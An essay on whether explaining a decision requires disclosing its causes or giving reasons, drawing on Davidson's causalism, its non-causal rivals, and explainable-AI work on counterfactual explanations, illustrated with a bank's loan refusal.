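# Whether Explaining a Decision Means Disclosing Its Causes or Giving Reasons

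## Causes, reasons and justifications

When someone asks why a person or institution made a decision, the answer may describe how the decision came about or give reasons for it. Philosophers, sociologists, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a good explanation must describe what really happened or need only give reasons that the asker can follow and dispute.

Suppose a bank refuses Ana a loan, telling her that her debts are too high, and she asks why. She may want to know which entries in her file, which rule, and which person or program produced the refusal. She may want to know what the loan officer saw as reasons for refusing her. Or she may be asking whether the bank was right to refuse her, which even a complete account of how the refusal came about would not answer. "Your debts are too high" sometimes answers all three questions, but it can also be a good answer to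 one and a bad answer to another.

Suppose Ana's file still lists a loan that she paid off last year. The officer turned her down because of her debts, as the letter says, but her debts did not justify the refusal. Or suppose her debts really are too high, but the officer never looked at them and refused her out of dislike for her neighbourhood. Her debts would then justify the refusal, even though they played no part in the officer's decision.

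### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers of action distinguish three kinds of reason. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is a consideration on which the decider actually based the decision. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the decider decided that way, even one the decider never considered. The standard survey is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way revised in 2024. It matches each kind of reason to a different question about an action: what favours it, what moved the agent, and what explains it.

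The survey's example is a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason for a government to introduce it. This may also be the government's own reason, in which case one fact is both normative and motivating. In the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the motive might instead be wholly or partly money, because ministers hold shares in a firm whose low-sugar drinks would gain from the tax. In the 2024 revision, a corrupt Chancellor wants to help her husband's drinks company. The health argument is equally good whatever the motive. But a minister with a financial motive who defended the tax by talking about obesity would mislead everyone about why the country has it, even though the point about obesity is true and relevant.

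A normative reason for a decision may not be enough to justify it. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Similarly, Ana's debts may be a reason to refuse her a loan, but her steady salary may be a stronger reason to grant it. The bank could then cite a genuine normative reason for refusing her and still have made the wrong decision. To justify the refusal, it would have to show that the reasons for refusing were strong enough when weighed against the reasons for lending.

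Motivating and explanatory reasons are harder to tell apart, because the same fact is often both. The encyclopedia distinguishes them with the case of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, since he is thinking about her and not about his own state of mind. But Desdemona is faithful, so the explanatory reason is that he believes she has been unfaithful. Similarly, when the file listed a loan that Ana had already paid off, the officer's motivating reason was her debts, and the explanatory reason was that the file was wrong.

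Sometimes what explains an action is not a reason the agent acted on. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, describes Fred, who gives a lot of money to charity because he is generous. His generosity explains why he gives, but he does not regard it as a reason to give. Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, so she did not stay away for any reason of her own. An application to a bank can likewise fail because a clerk lost a page. If explanations could cite only the decider's own reasons, the bank could not explain this outcome to the applicant.

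Alvarez treats these as three roles that a reason can play rather than three sorts of thing. A drop in temperature can be a reason to bring the tulips indoors, the reason for which a neighbour brought hers in, and the reason why the tulips left outside died. Which fact to mention also depends on what the asker already knows. Someone who knows that the spring was cold needs to hear that the owner left the tulips out. Similarly, Ana needs to hear the bank's limit if she already knows what she owes, or the figure in her file if she already knows the limit.

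### What "disclosing the causal process" can mean

The demand that an explanation disclose the causal process (the chain of events and states that produced the decision) is also ambiguous. People who make it may want any of three things, some of which are harder to supply than others.

The most ambitious demand is to see the whole mechanism, meaning the decider's inner parts (neurons in a person, program steps or network weights in a machine) and how they work together. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, draw on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who distinguishes knowing the algorithm as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what the program did on a particular run. The particular run may matter most to an applicant, since the rule and the code can both be correct while someone has mistyped her income. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining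 Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows how common such errors could be in COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, so if the people entering them make mistakes 1% of the time, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error.

A more modest demand is to disclose the difference-makers, the factors that would have changed the decision if one of them had been different and the rest the same. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) took this to be roughly what the law requires when people must explain themselves. They said an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar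 cases came out differently. Answering these questions doesn't require examining a system's internal workings. An investigator can test whether race played a part in a loan decision by resubmitting the application with only the race changed and seeing whether the decision changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare the flow of bits through a program to the flow of signals through neurons, which nobody asks a human decision-maker to trace.

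Another demand is that the stated reason be the one on which the decider acted. Here the asker already has an answer and wants to know whether it is honest. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) discuss Herbert, a personnel manager whose software leaves a candidate named April off its shortlist although he had put her among his own top three. The software may have noticed something he missed, or it may be biased against Black women. To tell which, Herbert needs to know what the recommendation was based on, and a plausible list of considerations that might have supported it would not help him. Baum and colleagues therefore ask for only the most relevant part of the information that actually contributed to the recommendation. When they apply the term "motivating reason" to software, they mean only information that plays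 a certain role in determining the output, and they do not imply that the program is aware of anything.

An explanation can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. A bank could print every weight in its scoring network and still leave Ana unable to tell which of her circumstances counted against her. A factor can make the difference without being anyone's reason, as the lost page did. It is also possible to act on a reason that doesn't make the difference. If the officer refused Ana because of her debts, but would have refused her anyway for having changed jobs last month, then her debts were the operative reason even though paying them off would not have changed the decision. Donald Davidson's argument that reasons are causes starts from the converse problem, in which someone has two reasons and acts on only one.

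Writers easily slip from one of these meanings to another. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that by an explanation of a decision people generally mean the reasons or justifications for that outcome, but in the next sentence they define an explanation as a description of the process that led from inputs to conclusion. Much of the dispute depends on which meaning people have in mind, and both sides can be right up to a point. Those who deny that explaining requires causal disclosure tend to be thinking of neurons and network weights, while those who insist on disclosure are often thinking of a bank that makes up a respectable reason afterwards.

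### Transparency and explainability

Researchers who study how to make machine decisions intelligible draw a related distinction between transparency and explainability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of that field, treats transparency as passive, calling a model transparent "if by itself it is understandable". Explainability is active and covers whatever a model does to clarify its workings for somebody. More generally, a decider is transparent if a person can inspect and follow its workings, and explainable if it, or someone speaking for it, can make its decisions understandable to a given audience.

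Transparency and explanation can occur separately. A bank might publish a scoring rule simple enough to work through by hand, yet employ nobody to tell Ana how it applied to her case. A human loan officer is about as opaque as a decider can be, but may still explain a refusal in a minute.

The meaning of "transparent" is not settled. Computer scientists long called a program transparent when it ran so smoothly that its users did not notice it, which is nearly the opposite of the present meaning. Brännström and colleagues, who developed their account while assessing a recruitment tool for a municipality, hold that a system is transparent *to* someone, rather than in itself, to the degree that its structure can settle the questions that person's role entitles her to ask. A rejected candidate and an auditor have different questions, so the same tool may be transparent to one and not to the other.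 This brings transparency closer to what others call explainability, except that their account requires only that a true answer be available, whether or not the person would understand it.

The distinction matters to the wider dispute because the sociologist Elena Esposito builds on it in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023). She concludes from the survey's contrast between passive and active that a system can explain itself while its workings stay hidden. That seems right, but Arrieta and colleagues also describe an explanation as an interface that is both comprehensible and an "accurate proxy of the decision maker". By that definition, an explanation must be accurate even if the system is not transparent. A bank that keeps its scoring program closed still owes Ana a true statement about what the program did with her application.

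### The disclosure view and the reasons view

According to the disclosure view, a good explanation must reveal what actually produced the decision. The strongest motive for this view is that people act on explanations, and acting on a false one wastes effort. Brännström and colleagues argue that an explanation that is not true of the underlying process does not provide the benefits people want from it, such as being able to contest the decision. Rudin shows how a false explanation can look like a good one. Suppose a program predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not explicitly use race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model built to imitate the program could closely match its predictions while giving the false explanation that a man is predicted to be arrested because he is Black.

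According to the reasons view, a good explanation need only give reasons that its recipient can understand, answer and contest. The strongest argument for this view is that people have always explained themselves to one another without anyone inspecting a brain. Esposito counts an explanation as successful if the other party understands enough to "respond, object, elaborate", and she sees nothing wrong with post-hoc explanations, which a separate process produces after the decision. She does not claim that a successful explanation is enough to make the use of algorithms responsible. People may fully understand what a machine communicates and still misuse its results.

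Holders of either view can differ among themselves on the three demands. Rudin wants the mechanism to be readable, at least where the stakes are high. Doshi-Velez and colleagues and Baum and colleagues can accept an unreadable mechanism, but they would reject an explanation that named a factor that played no part in the decision. Esposito goes further, expecting the information in an explanation to differ in most cases from the information the machine used. The two views therefore disagree less about whether an explanation must disclose neurons and code than about whether it must give the operative reason. The hard case is the officer who disliked Ana's neighbourhood. The letter cites her debts, which really were too high, and she can understand that reason, check it against her bank statements and take it up with the manager. But even if she wins that argument, she will have refuted a consideration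 that played no part in the officer's decision.

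## Whether a reason must be a cause to explain a choice

The bank's letter to Ana cites her debts, but the officer refused her because he dislikes her neighbourhood. To explain what is wrong with the letter, we have to say how the reason a person acted on differs from a reason that would only have supported the same act. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether an account of this difference must mention causes. If it must, anyone who states a person's reasons is also saying something about how the decision came about, which makes it harder to separate giving reasons from disclosing causes.

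### The view that reasons are not causes

Around 1960 many philosophers of action thought that explaining a choice did not require mentioning its causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, they believed that reasons could not be causes of anything. In their opinion, even someone who says "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" is not citing the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Many of them were following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Queloz (2018) explains in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism* that Wittgenstein thought people ask for a reason when an act puzzles them, and that the reason removes the puzzle by showing what kind of act it was and how it fits with the rest of what the person says and does.

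A. I. Melden gives the example of a driver who raises his arm as he comes to a turn. If a passenger asks why, the driver can answer that he is signalling. On Melden's account, this answer redescribes the movement as a signal rather than naming an earlier event that made the arm go up. A passenger who knows the rules of the road can then see what the driver was doing and why it made sense there. Melden concluded that causal explanations are "wholly irrelevant to the understanding we seek" of human action.

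Gilbert Ryle and Elizabeth Anscombe held related views. Ryle discussed a man who boasts to a stranger out of vanity. He thought that explaining the boast by the man's vanity places it in a pattern: whenever the man sees a chance to win admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. Anscombe's best-known example, which Fritts discusses in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, is a person pumping poisoned water to a house full of Nazis. She can explain why she is moving her arm up and down by saying that she is pumping water, and why she is pumping by saying that she is poisoning the people in the house. Each explanation gives a wider description of what she is already doing.

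William Dray held that historians explain an action by showing that it was the thing to do in the circumstances. The discussion note *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out the form of such an explanation: the agent was in a certain kind of situation, the thing to do in that situation is x, and therefore the agent did x. Carl Hempel, who thought that explanations need general laws, replaced the middle step with the claims that the agent was rational and that any rational agent in that situation will probably do x. This closes a gap, because people often fail to do the thing to do. But even Hempel's version fits someone who did the rational thing for an unrelated reason. Rational loan officers may generally refuse applicants with debts like Ana's, and this officer may be rational, yet he may still have refused her out of dislike.

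Opponents of the causal view also argued that reasons could not be causes even in principle. A cause and its effect must be two separate things, they said, whereas raising the arm and signalling are one act under two descriptions. People learn from experience what causes what, but the link between wanting to turn on a light and turning it on seems to be a matter of meaning. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré added that causal claims imply laws, while saying that a man did something because someone threatened him does not imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances. Another argument was that people usually know their own reasons without observing themselves or collecting evidence, but need observation or evidence to find out about causes.

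### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson attacked this whole position in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He agreed with his opponents that a reason redescribes an action and gives it a place in a pattern. He denied that this is all it does. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind, and believes that this act is of that kind.
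2. Someone can have such an attitude and belief, and do the act, without doing it for that reason.
3. To explain an act by a reason is therefore to say more than that the person had the reason and did the act.
4. The best account of what more one says is that the reason caused the act.

The attitude and belief in the first premise make up what Davidson calls a primary reason. He calls the attitude a "pro attitude", a term that covers desires, moral principles, social conventions and passing whims. A man who exercises to lose weight has a pro attitude towards things that will make him thinner and believes that exercise is one of them. People rarely mention both halves, because one usually makes the other obvious. If the officer really refused Ana because of her debts, his primary reason was that he wanted to turn away people who might not repay and believed she was one of them.

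The belief has to concern the act under a particular description. Davidson imagines flipping a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it isn't his reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, an officer who refuses Ana may thereby break the bank's fair-lending rules, although he had no reason for breaking them and may not know that he did.

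Davidson treats reasons as states of mind, whereas Alvarez and many others would say that the officer's motivating reason was Ana's debts, not his beliefs about them. The difference matters less here than it seems, since on either view one can still ask whether he refused her because of what he believed about her debts.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* illustrates it with a woman who turns on the television because she is lonely and wants company. Her favourite programme is on, and her wish to see it gives her a reason to turn on the television, but she does not act for that reason. A primary reason always justifies an act in a thin sense, since it shows that there was something to be said for the act from the agent's own point of view. Her wish to see the programme justifies the act in this sense, although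 it played no part in her turning on the television.

This is why the word "because" is central to Davidson's argument. Someone who offers only a justification and a pattern has explained how the act could make sense, but not why it happened. Melden's driver knows that he is approaching a turn, that he ought to signal, and that one signals by raising an arm, and he raises his arm. All of this could be true of a driver who was waving to a friend. If Melden replies that the driver must raise his arm *because* he ought to signal, he has used the word he was supposed to explain. The only account of it Davidson could find was that the reason caused the act. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, rightly calls this an inference to the best explanation. Opponents are therefore free to look for a better explanation, which is why philosophers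 often call the argument "Davidson's challenge".

Ana's case needs a small change to show the force of the challenge. An officer who never looked at her debts had no belief about them, so they did not give him a primary reason. Suppose instead that he read the file carefully and sincerely thinks that people with such debts should not get loans, but refused her because of where she lives. The letter would then describe her debts and his opinion of them accurately, and would be false only in saying that he refused her because of her debts.

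Davidson also answered the arguments that reasons could not be causes. Redescribing an event does not stop it from having a cause, and people often describe an event by its cause, as when they call an injury a burn. A connection in meaning does not rule out a causal one either. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, yet something did cause the fire. The words used to describe two events can make a causal statement true by definition without changing whether one event caused the other.

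Davidson's answer about self-knowledge is weaker. He points out that people don't know their reasons infallibly, and can be wrong about them particularly when they have one reason that flatters them and one that doesn't. A man who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which reason moved him. But Davidson also accepts that people usually know their reasons without evidence, and Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, objects that Davidson never explains how anyone could know a causal relation in that way. If a reason is a cause, an officer's sincere account of his own reasons is a causal judgement, and experiments can test how often such judgements are right.

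### Causes that work in the wrong way

The most famous difficulty for Davidson's theory is that a reason can cause an act in the wrong way. "Freedom to Act" (1973) gives the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief would have been a reason for letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he did not do so for that reason, or even intentionally.

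Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Some chains go wrong outside the agent, as in an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the result must come about roughly as the agent had planned. This may rule out the pig case, since the gunman expected the bullet to kill. It doesn't help with the climber, whose chain goes wrong between his thoughts and his hand. Davidson considered adding that the belief and desire must first cause the climber to *want* to loosen his hold. But that want could unnerve him too, so the same problem would return. Davidson finally wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reason for it.

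Speaks notes that the 1963 paper gave only necessary conditions for acting for a reason. The climber example shows that having a reason that causes the act is not sufficient, so the theory must add that the reason causes it "in the right way". The example does not show that anyone ever acts for a reason that plays no causal part. Speaks mentions one proposal, that the attitudes must keep guiding a bodily movement throughout. This would rule out the climber, whose thoughts set off the slip without steering it. Others may think that "guiding" just renames what needed explaining. Queloz makes the sharper complaint that causalists promised to say what acting for a reason is, but so far cannot do so without relying on that same notion.

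The difficulty affects what a refusal letter should say. Suppose the officer does not want the bank to have customers from Ana's neighbourhood. Seeing her address agitates him so much that he misreads her income, and he refuses her because he thinks she earns too little. His prejudice caused the refusal and could have been his reason for it, but he acted on his belief about her income. A letter citing her income would state his motivating reason correctly but leave out much of what Ana would want to know. If the letter instead said that he refused her to exclude people from her neighbourhood, it would be false, even though it named a cause of the refusal.

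### Answers without causes

Davidson rested his case on the lack of any satisfactory alternative, so finding one would weaken it. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, tests the alternatives on the example of Amélie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve. She goes only to meet Carol. A causalist can say that the first reason caused the trip and the second did not. Someone who rejects the causal account has to find another difference between the two reasons.

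Carl Ginet, who rejects causes at least for free actions, appeals to the intention that accompanies the trip. Amélie intends to meet Carol by going to Chicago, and she has no such intention about Steve. For Ginet, this is enough to make Carol her reason, whether or not anything caused her to go. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to purpose. Amélie is travelling *in order to* meet Carol, and they hold that facts about what an act is for are basic and do not reduce to facts about causes. Capraru, though a causalist, concedes that both answers meet the challenge as Davidson posed it. A critic may feel that they only restate the challenge, since one can still ask what makes it true that she is going in order to see Carol. But causalists are in a weak position to make this objection while their own theory relies on the phrase "in the right way" without explaining it.

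Fritts takes up Anscombe's idea that people explain an act by citing a larger activity to which it belongs. A woman buying eggs may be making omelettes for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt and writing a philosophy paper that will need an experiment with eggs. Each activity would make sense of the purchase. Unlike some who share this approach, Fritts thinks an explanation must do more than make sense of an act, because a false context can do that too. A real explanation must be capable of being false. Fritts argues that facts about what the woman would do make it true that she is buying the eggs for the omelettes. For example, if her partner phoned to say that nobody wanted omelettes any more, she might put the eggs back.

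Capraru replies with a counterexample. He goes to the supermarket because avocados are 30% off on Thursdays. He is also running out of yoghurt, but the avocados come to mind first and he never thinks about the yoghurt. If the shop had cancelled the discount, he would have checked his shopping list, noticed the yoghurt and gone anyway. The avocados are therefore his reason for going, even though he would have gone without them. Fritts also reports a more general objection from the philosopher Sarah Paul, who doubts that facts about what someone would have done could make a statement about their reason true, even if they imply that it is true. Her doubt seems reasonable. The fact that the woman would put the eggs back is good evidence that she wanted them for omelettes, but it seems to result from her reason rather than make it her reason.

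Followers of Wittgenstein look for a person's reason in the pattern of that person's life. Queloz recounts a story from one of Wittgenstein's lectures, in which Wittgenstein is walking by a river with a student named Taylor, who suddenly stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor may have been pointing at something, or he may have unconsciously hated his teacher. Wittgenstein thought we would decide between these explanations by asking whether a church steeple was in view, whether Taylor had ever seemed unfriendly, and whether he generally told the truth about such things. On this account, Taylor's reason is the one that makes the best sense of everything he says and does, and nobody needs to look for a cause.

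William Child objects that the way people tell two things apart may differ from what makes them different. A birdwatcher can distinguish a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and length, without thinking about causes, but what makes it a garden warbler's song is that a garden warbler produced it. Queloz answers that this shows only that reasons *could* differ in their causes, when Davidson needs to show that they must. That is a fair reply, but the example does show that a good method for finding someone's reason does not settle what it is to be the reason. The same distinction limits an objection to Davidson from Hutto (1999), who argues in *A cause for concern* that calling reasons causes does not help explain how we determine the reasons for which we act. Davidson could agree, since he was trying to say what it is to act on a reason, not how to discover which reason somebody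 acted on.

The two questions differ most clearly when people deceive themselves. Kietzmann describes Adrian, who gives money to his friend Betty when she is in financial trouble. Adrian thinks he is doing it to help her, but he really wants to appear generous to himself and others. Kietzmann draws on Anscombe's work to suggest that a person's reason is the one she knows, without observing herself, that she is acting on. This gives the wrong answer about Adrian, so Kietzmann adds a suggestion from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, for whom the effective reason is the one in whose light we understand the action. The agent's own account normally settles what that reason is, but outsiders may overrule it when another story fits better with the agent's character and past. If Adrian comes to agree with them, von Wright thinks, he has connected what he did with his motives in a new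 way, rather than discovered a causal connection that was there all along. Von Wright even said that such explanations are neither true nor false, though he admitted that he was exaggerating.

This is the non-causal theory that departs furthest from the disclosure view, and it is hard to accept in a case like Ana's. Suppose the officer has lent prudently for twenty years and never shown any prejudice, but one afternoon refuses Ana a loan out of dislike. The explanation that best fits his character is that he was worried about her debts, but it is wrong. Ryle's critics had similarly argued that a man can boast from vanity even if he does so only once. Capraru adds that theories of this kind make people look more rational than they are, because the reason that makes most sense of an act is often better than the one that moved the person. He also worries that two observers who know different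 things about someone might arrive at different motives, with nothing further to decide between them. A court considering whether Ana had suffered discrimination would need to know which motive was the real one.

Since Capraru thinks that Davidson's original challenge has failed, he offers another argument that reasons are causes. People do what they have reason to do so often that one can predict their actions from their reasons much better than by chance. We would expect this if reasons cause actions, but otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence. A follower of Ginet could reply that intentions cause actions and that people form their intentions in light of their reasons. But then he has to explain why intentions match reasons so well, and the obvious explanation is again that reasons cause them. Capraru allows that some hidden common cause might produce both the reasons and the actions,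 and he claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. He also leaves open whether people *mean* that a reason caused an act when they say "because". The argument is persuasive support for the view that reasons generally have effects, but it bears less directly on what makes Carol, and not Steve, the reason for one particular trip.

Much of this disagreement makes no difference to someone who wants an honest answer. If Amélie tells Steve that she came to Chicago to see him, her statement is false according to Davidson, Ginet, Sehon and Fritts, though they differ about what makes it false. One can therefore criticize the bank's letter without first proving that reasons are causes. Only someone who takes von Wright's exaggeration literally, and denies that there is any truth about which reason moved the officer, has to give up that criticism.

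### Knowing the cause without knowing the law

Hart and Honoré's objection remains. If every causal claim implies a law, and there is no law that loan officers refuse everyone with debts like Ana's, then it seems that her debts, or the officer's belief about them, cannot have caused the refusal. Davidson thought it hopeless to refine the generalisation into a law by distinguishing kinds of debts and kinds of officers, because a person usually weighs several reasons, and a law could predict the outcome only if it included a measure of each reason's strength.

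He replied that one can know a cause without knowing any law that covers it. Someone who sees a rock hit a window can be certain that the rock broke it, although hardly anyone could predict which blows will break which windows. The generalization "Fragile things tend to break when something hits them hard enough" only gives us grounds for thinking that there is a law covering such cases. It is not a rough version of that law, which would be quantitative and would use quite different concepts.

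Davidson distinguishes two readings of David Hume's view that causes involve regularities. "A caused B" might imply a particular law stated in the terms we used to describe A and B, or it might imply only that some law fits the two events under some description. Davidson defends the weaker reading with the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law relating events on those pages, and he says it is only slightly less silly to look for one relating hurricanes and catastrophes. The laws that cover an officer's belief and his refusal may likewise be neurological, chemical or physical, and need not mention beliefs or refusals. In later essays Davidson argued that there are no strict laws about beliefs and desires at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that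 he takes it on faith that a law lies behind every case of cause and effect. But people who doubt this have even less need to produce a law before they name a cause.

A cause has the same effect however we describe it, but whether we have explained the effect depends on the description. Queloz compares the statement that the mathematician Alan Turing died because he bit into an apple with the statement that he died because he ingested cyanide. Both refer to the same event, but only the second explains the death. This suggests why a complete record of the neurons firing in the officer's head might contain the cause of Ana's refusal and still not explain it to her.

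An explanation can also be causal without naming the event that was the cause. Queloz's examples are a car that crashed because the driver was drunk and a glass that broke because it was fragile. Drunkenness and fragility are not events, and someone may know that the driver was drunk without knowing what happened in the seconds before the crash. Similarly, what the officer believed about Ana's debts could explain why he refused her. The event that triggered the refusal might have been his noticing a figure in her file, just as Davidson suggests that Melden's driver raised his arm when he noticed the turn coming up. Queloz uses this to reconcile the two sides. Wittgenstein's followers can still hold that a reason is what a person has in mind and not a cause, while Davidson's can still hold that citing what someone believed or wanted causally explains why they acted.

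If Davidson is right, a bank that says it refused Ana because of her debts is making a causal claim. The claim is false if the officer's dislike caused the refusal, however bad her debts are. But it can be true, and the bank can know it is true, even if nobody knows how the officer's brain turned a figure on a page into a refusal. Several people may have watched the rock hit the window, but nobody can watch a belief about debts lead to a refusal. Davidson explains what would make the bank's statement true, but Ana still needs a way to find out whether it is.

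## Naming what made the difference without showing the mechanism

Suppose a computer program decides on loans at Ana's bank. Nobody could watch the officer's belief about her debts lead to a refusal, but the bank can test the program by resubmitting her application with a smaller debt. If the answer changes, the bank can tell Ana that her debt made a difference, even if it doesn't know how the program works. On several theories of explanation, this counts as a causal explanation. But many things usually make a difference, and the bank can choose which to mention.

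### Part of a causal history

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is always enormous. An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together cause a crash, and each of them has causes of its own. The history also includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis thought that people who argue over whether the tyre or the drink was *the* cause can agree about the whole history and disagree only about which part matters for their purposes.

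Nobody could state an event's whole causal history, so every explanation leaves out most of it. Carl Hempel had compared naming a cause without the relevant laws to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which gives the reader nothing until he finds it. Lewis replied that the treasure is instead scattered over the seabed by a shipwreck, so each coin is worth having even though nobody will ever find them all. An explanation need not even name a cause. If a CIA man is present when a head of state drops dead, calling this "just coincidence" rules out a plot in the recent history. A doctor who says that opium has a "dormitive virtue" tells us very little, but he does rule out that opium is inert and that the merchants secretly give their customers something else that puts them to sleep.

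On this account, a short statement that leaves out the mechanism can still explain. But it has to be true, and Lewis saw no merit in telling people what they hope to hear. He also thought a true explanation can be unsatisfactory because it covers a part of the causal history the asker doesn't care about.

People can indicate which causes they want to hear about by asking why one thing happened rather than another. Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979. If someone asks why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he can answer that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it is the wrong answer because it would equally have been a cause of a visit to Oxford. Answering a contrastive question means giving a difference between what led to the actual event and what would have led to the alternative.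 Sometimes there is no such difference. If a bank drew lots between two equally good applicants, it could tell the loser how she came to be in the draw, but not why she lost rather than won.

### Changing one thing

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, the philosopher James Woodward (1997) argued that an explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. With the textbook formula for the electric field around a long charged wire, we can work out how the field would change if the wire carried more charge or if we measured farther away. The physics behind it also shows that the field doesn't depend on whether the wire is copper or iron.

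An "if" statement can be true without identifying a cause. When a barometer falls, a storm often follows, and in one sense there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen. But turning the needle by hand doesn't prevent a storm, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Woodward therefore counts only what would happen after an *intervention* on the suspected cause. The intervention must be wholly responsible for the change in that cause, affect the outcome only through that cause, and be uncorrelated with other causes of the outcome. Editing only the debt on a copy of Ana's application comes close to meeting these conditions, but comparing her with applicants who owe less does not, because they may also live in different places.

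Woodward's paper deals with general patterns, not single events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* adds that his approach also counts many true statements about single cases as explanatory, because they answer the same sort of question.

An outcome can pass this test while its mechanism remains unknown. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out, a randomized trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Philosophers disagree about how much an explanation lacks without the mechanism. Carl Craver thinks even the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse was only a "mechanism sketch", because it gave a role to channels in the cell membrane without identifying the molecules that open and close them. His critics answer that leaving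 out detail can improve an explanation.

Michael Strevens's theory supports this view. To explain why a window broke, he would start from the full physical story and remove everything not needed to guarantee that it broke. He would remove the paths of the splinters, because they concern how the window broke, not whether it did. For the same reason, he would leave the transistors in the bank's computer out of an explanation of why the bank refused Ana. But this procedure doesn't let the bank leave out whatever it likes, as the arithmetic of her application shows.

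### Ana's score

Suppose the program starts with an applicant's income, subtracts twice the debt, and subtracts another 15 if the applicant lives in one of several listed postcodes. Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the program approves anyone who scores 50 or more. Ana earns 80, owes 10 and lives in a listed postcode, so she scores 80 − 20 − 15 = 45.

| Change to Ana's application | Score | Decision |
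|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | Refused |
| Debt of 7.5 instead of 10 | 50 | Approved |
| Income of 85 instead of 80 | 50 | Approved |
| No postcode penalty | 60 | Approved |

"Your debt was too high" passes Woodward's test and gives Ana some of the causal history of the refusal. It is also useful, since she could pay off 2,500 euros and apply again. But it leaves out the postcode penalty, which is the factor she would most want to dispute. Removing that penalty would give her three times the points she needs. The postcode is also part of what makes the bank's statement true. Her debt would be acceptable elsewhere in the city, where an applicant earning 80 may owe 15, rather than the 7.5 allowed in a listed postcode.

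The right contrastive question would reveal this. Ana's colleague Ben has the same income and debt as she does, but he lives across the river and scores 60. If she asks why the bank refused her rather than Ben, her debt doesn't explain the difference. If she asks about her neighbour Clara, who also earns 80 but owes only 5 and scores 55, the debt is the right answer and the postcode is irrelevant. But Ana has to know about Ben before she can ask about him.

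Strevens's procedure would include the postcode even without a comparison to Ben. Her income and debt alone do not guarantee a refusal, since Ben got his loan with the same figures. An income of no more than 80, a debt above 7.5 and a listed postcode together do guarantee it. A bank that has to state sufficient conditions for the refusal must therefore mention the postcode, but it could leave the postcode out if it only had to name a change that would have reversed the refusal.

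### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for such changes into a method. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earned £30,000 and would have offered him one if he had earned £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time, and they argued that people can do all this without understanding the program's internal logic.

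The method looks for an altered application that gets the desired result while differing as little as possible from the real one. It leaves the scoring program as it is and searches for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the altered application's score, y′ is the score the applicant wanted, and d measures how far apart the two applications are. The computer keeps raising the weight λ until the altered application scores close enough to y′.

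The explanation then depends on how d measures distance. Income and years of employment have no common unit, so Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by that factor's median absolute deviation (the median distance of applicants' values from the median value) and adding up the results. This measure tends to produce explanations that change only a few factors, which makes them easier to state.

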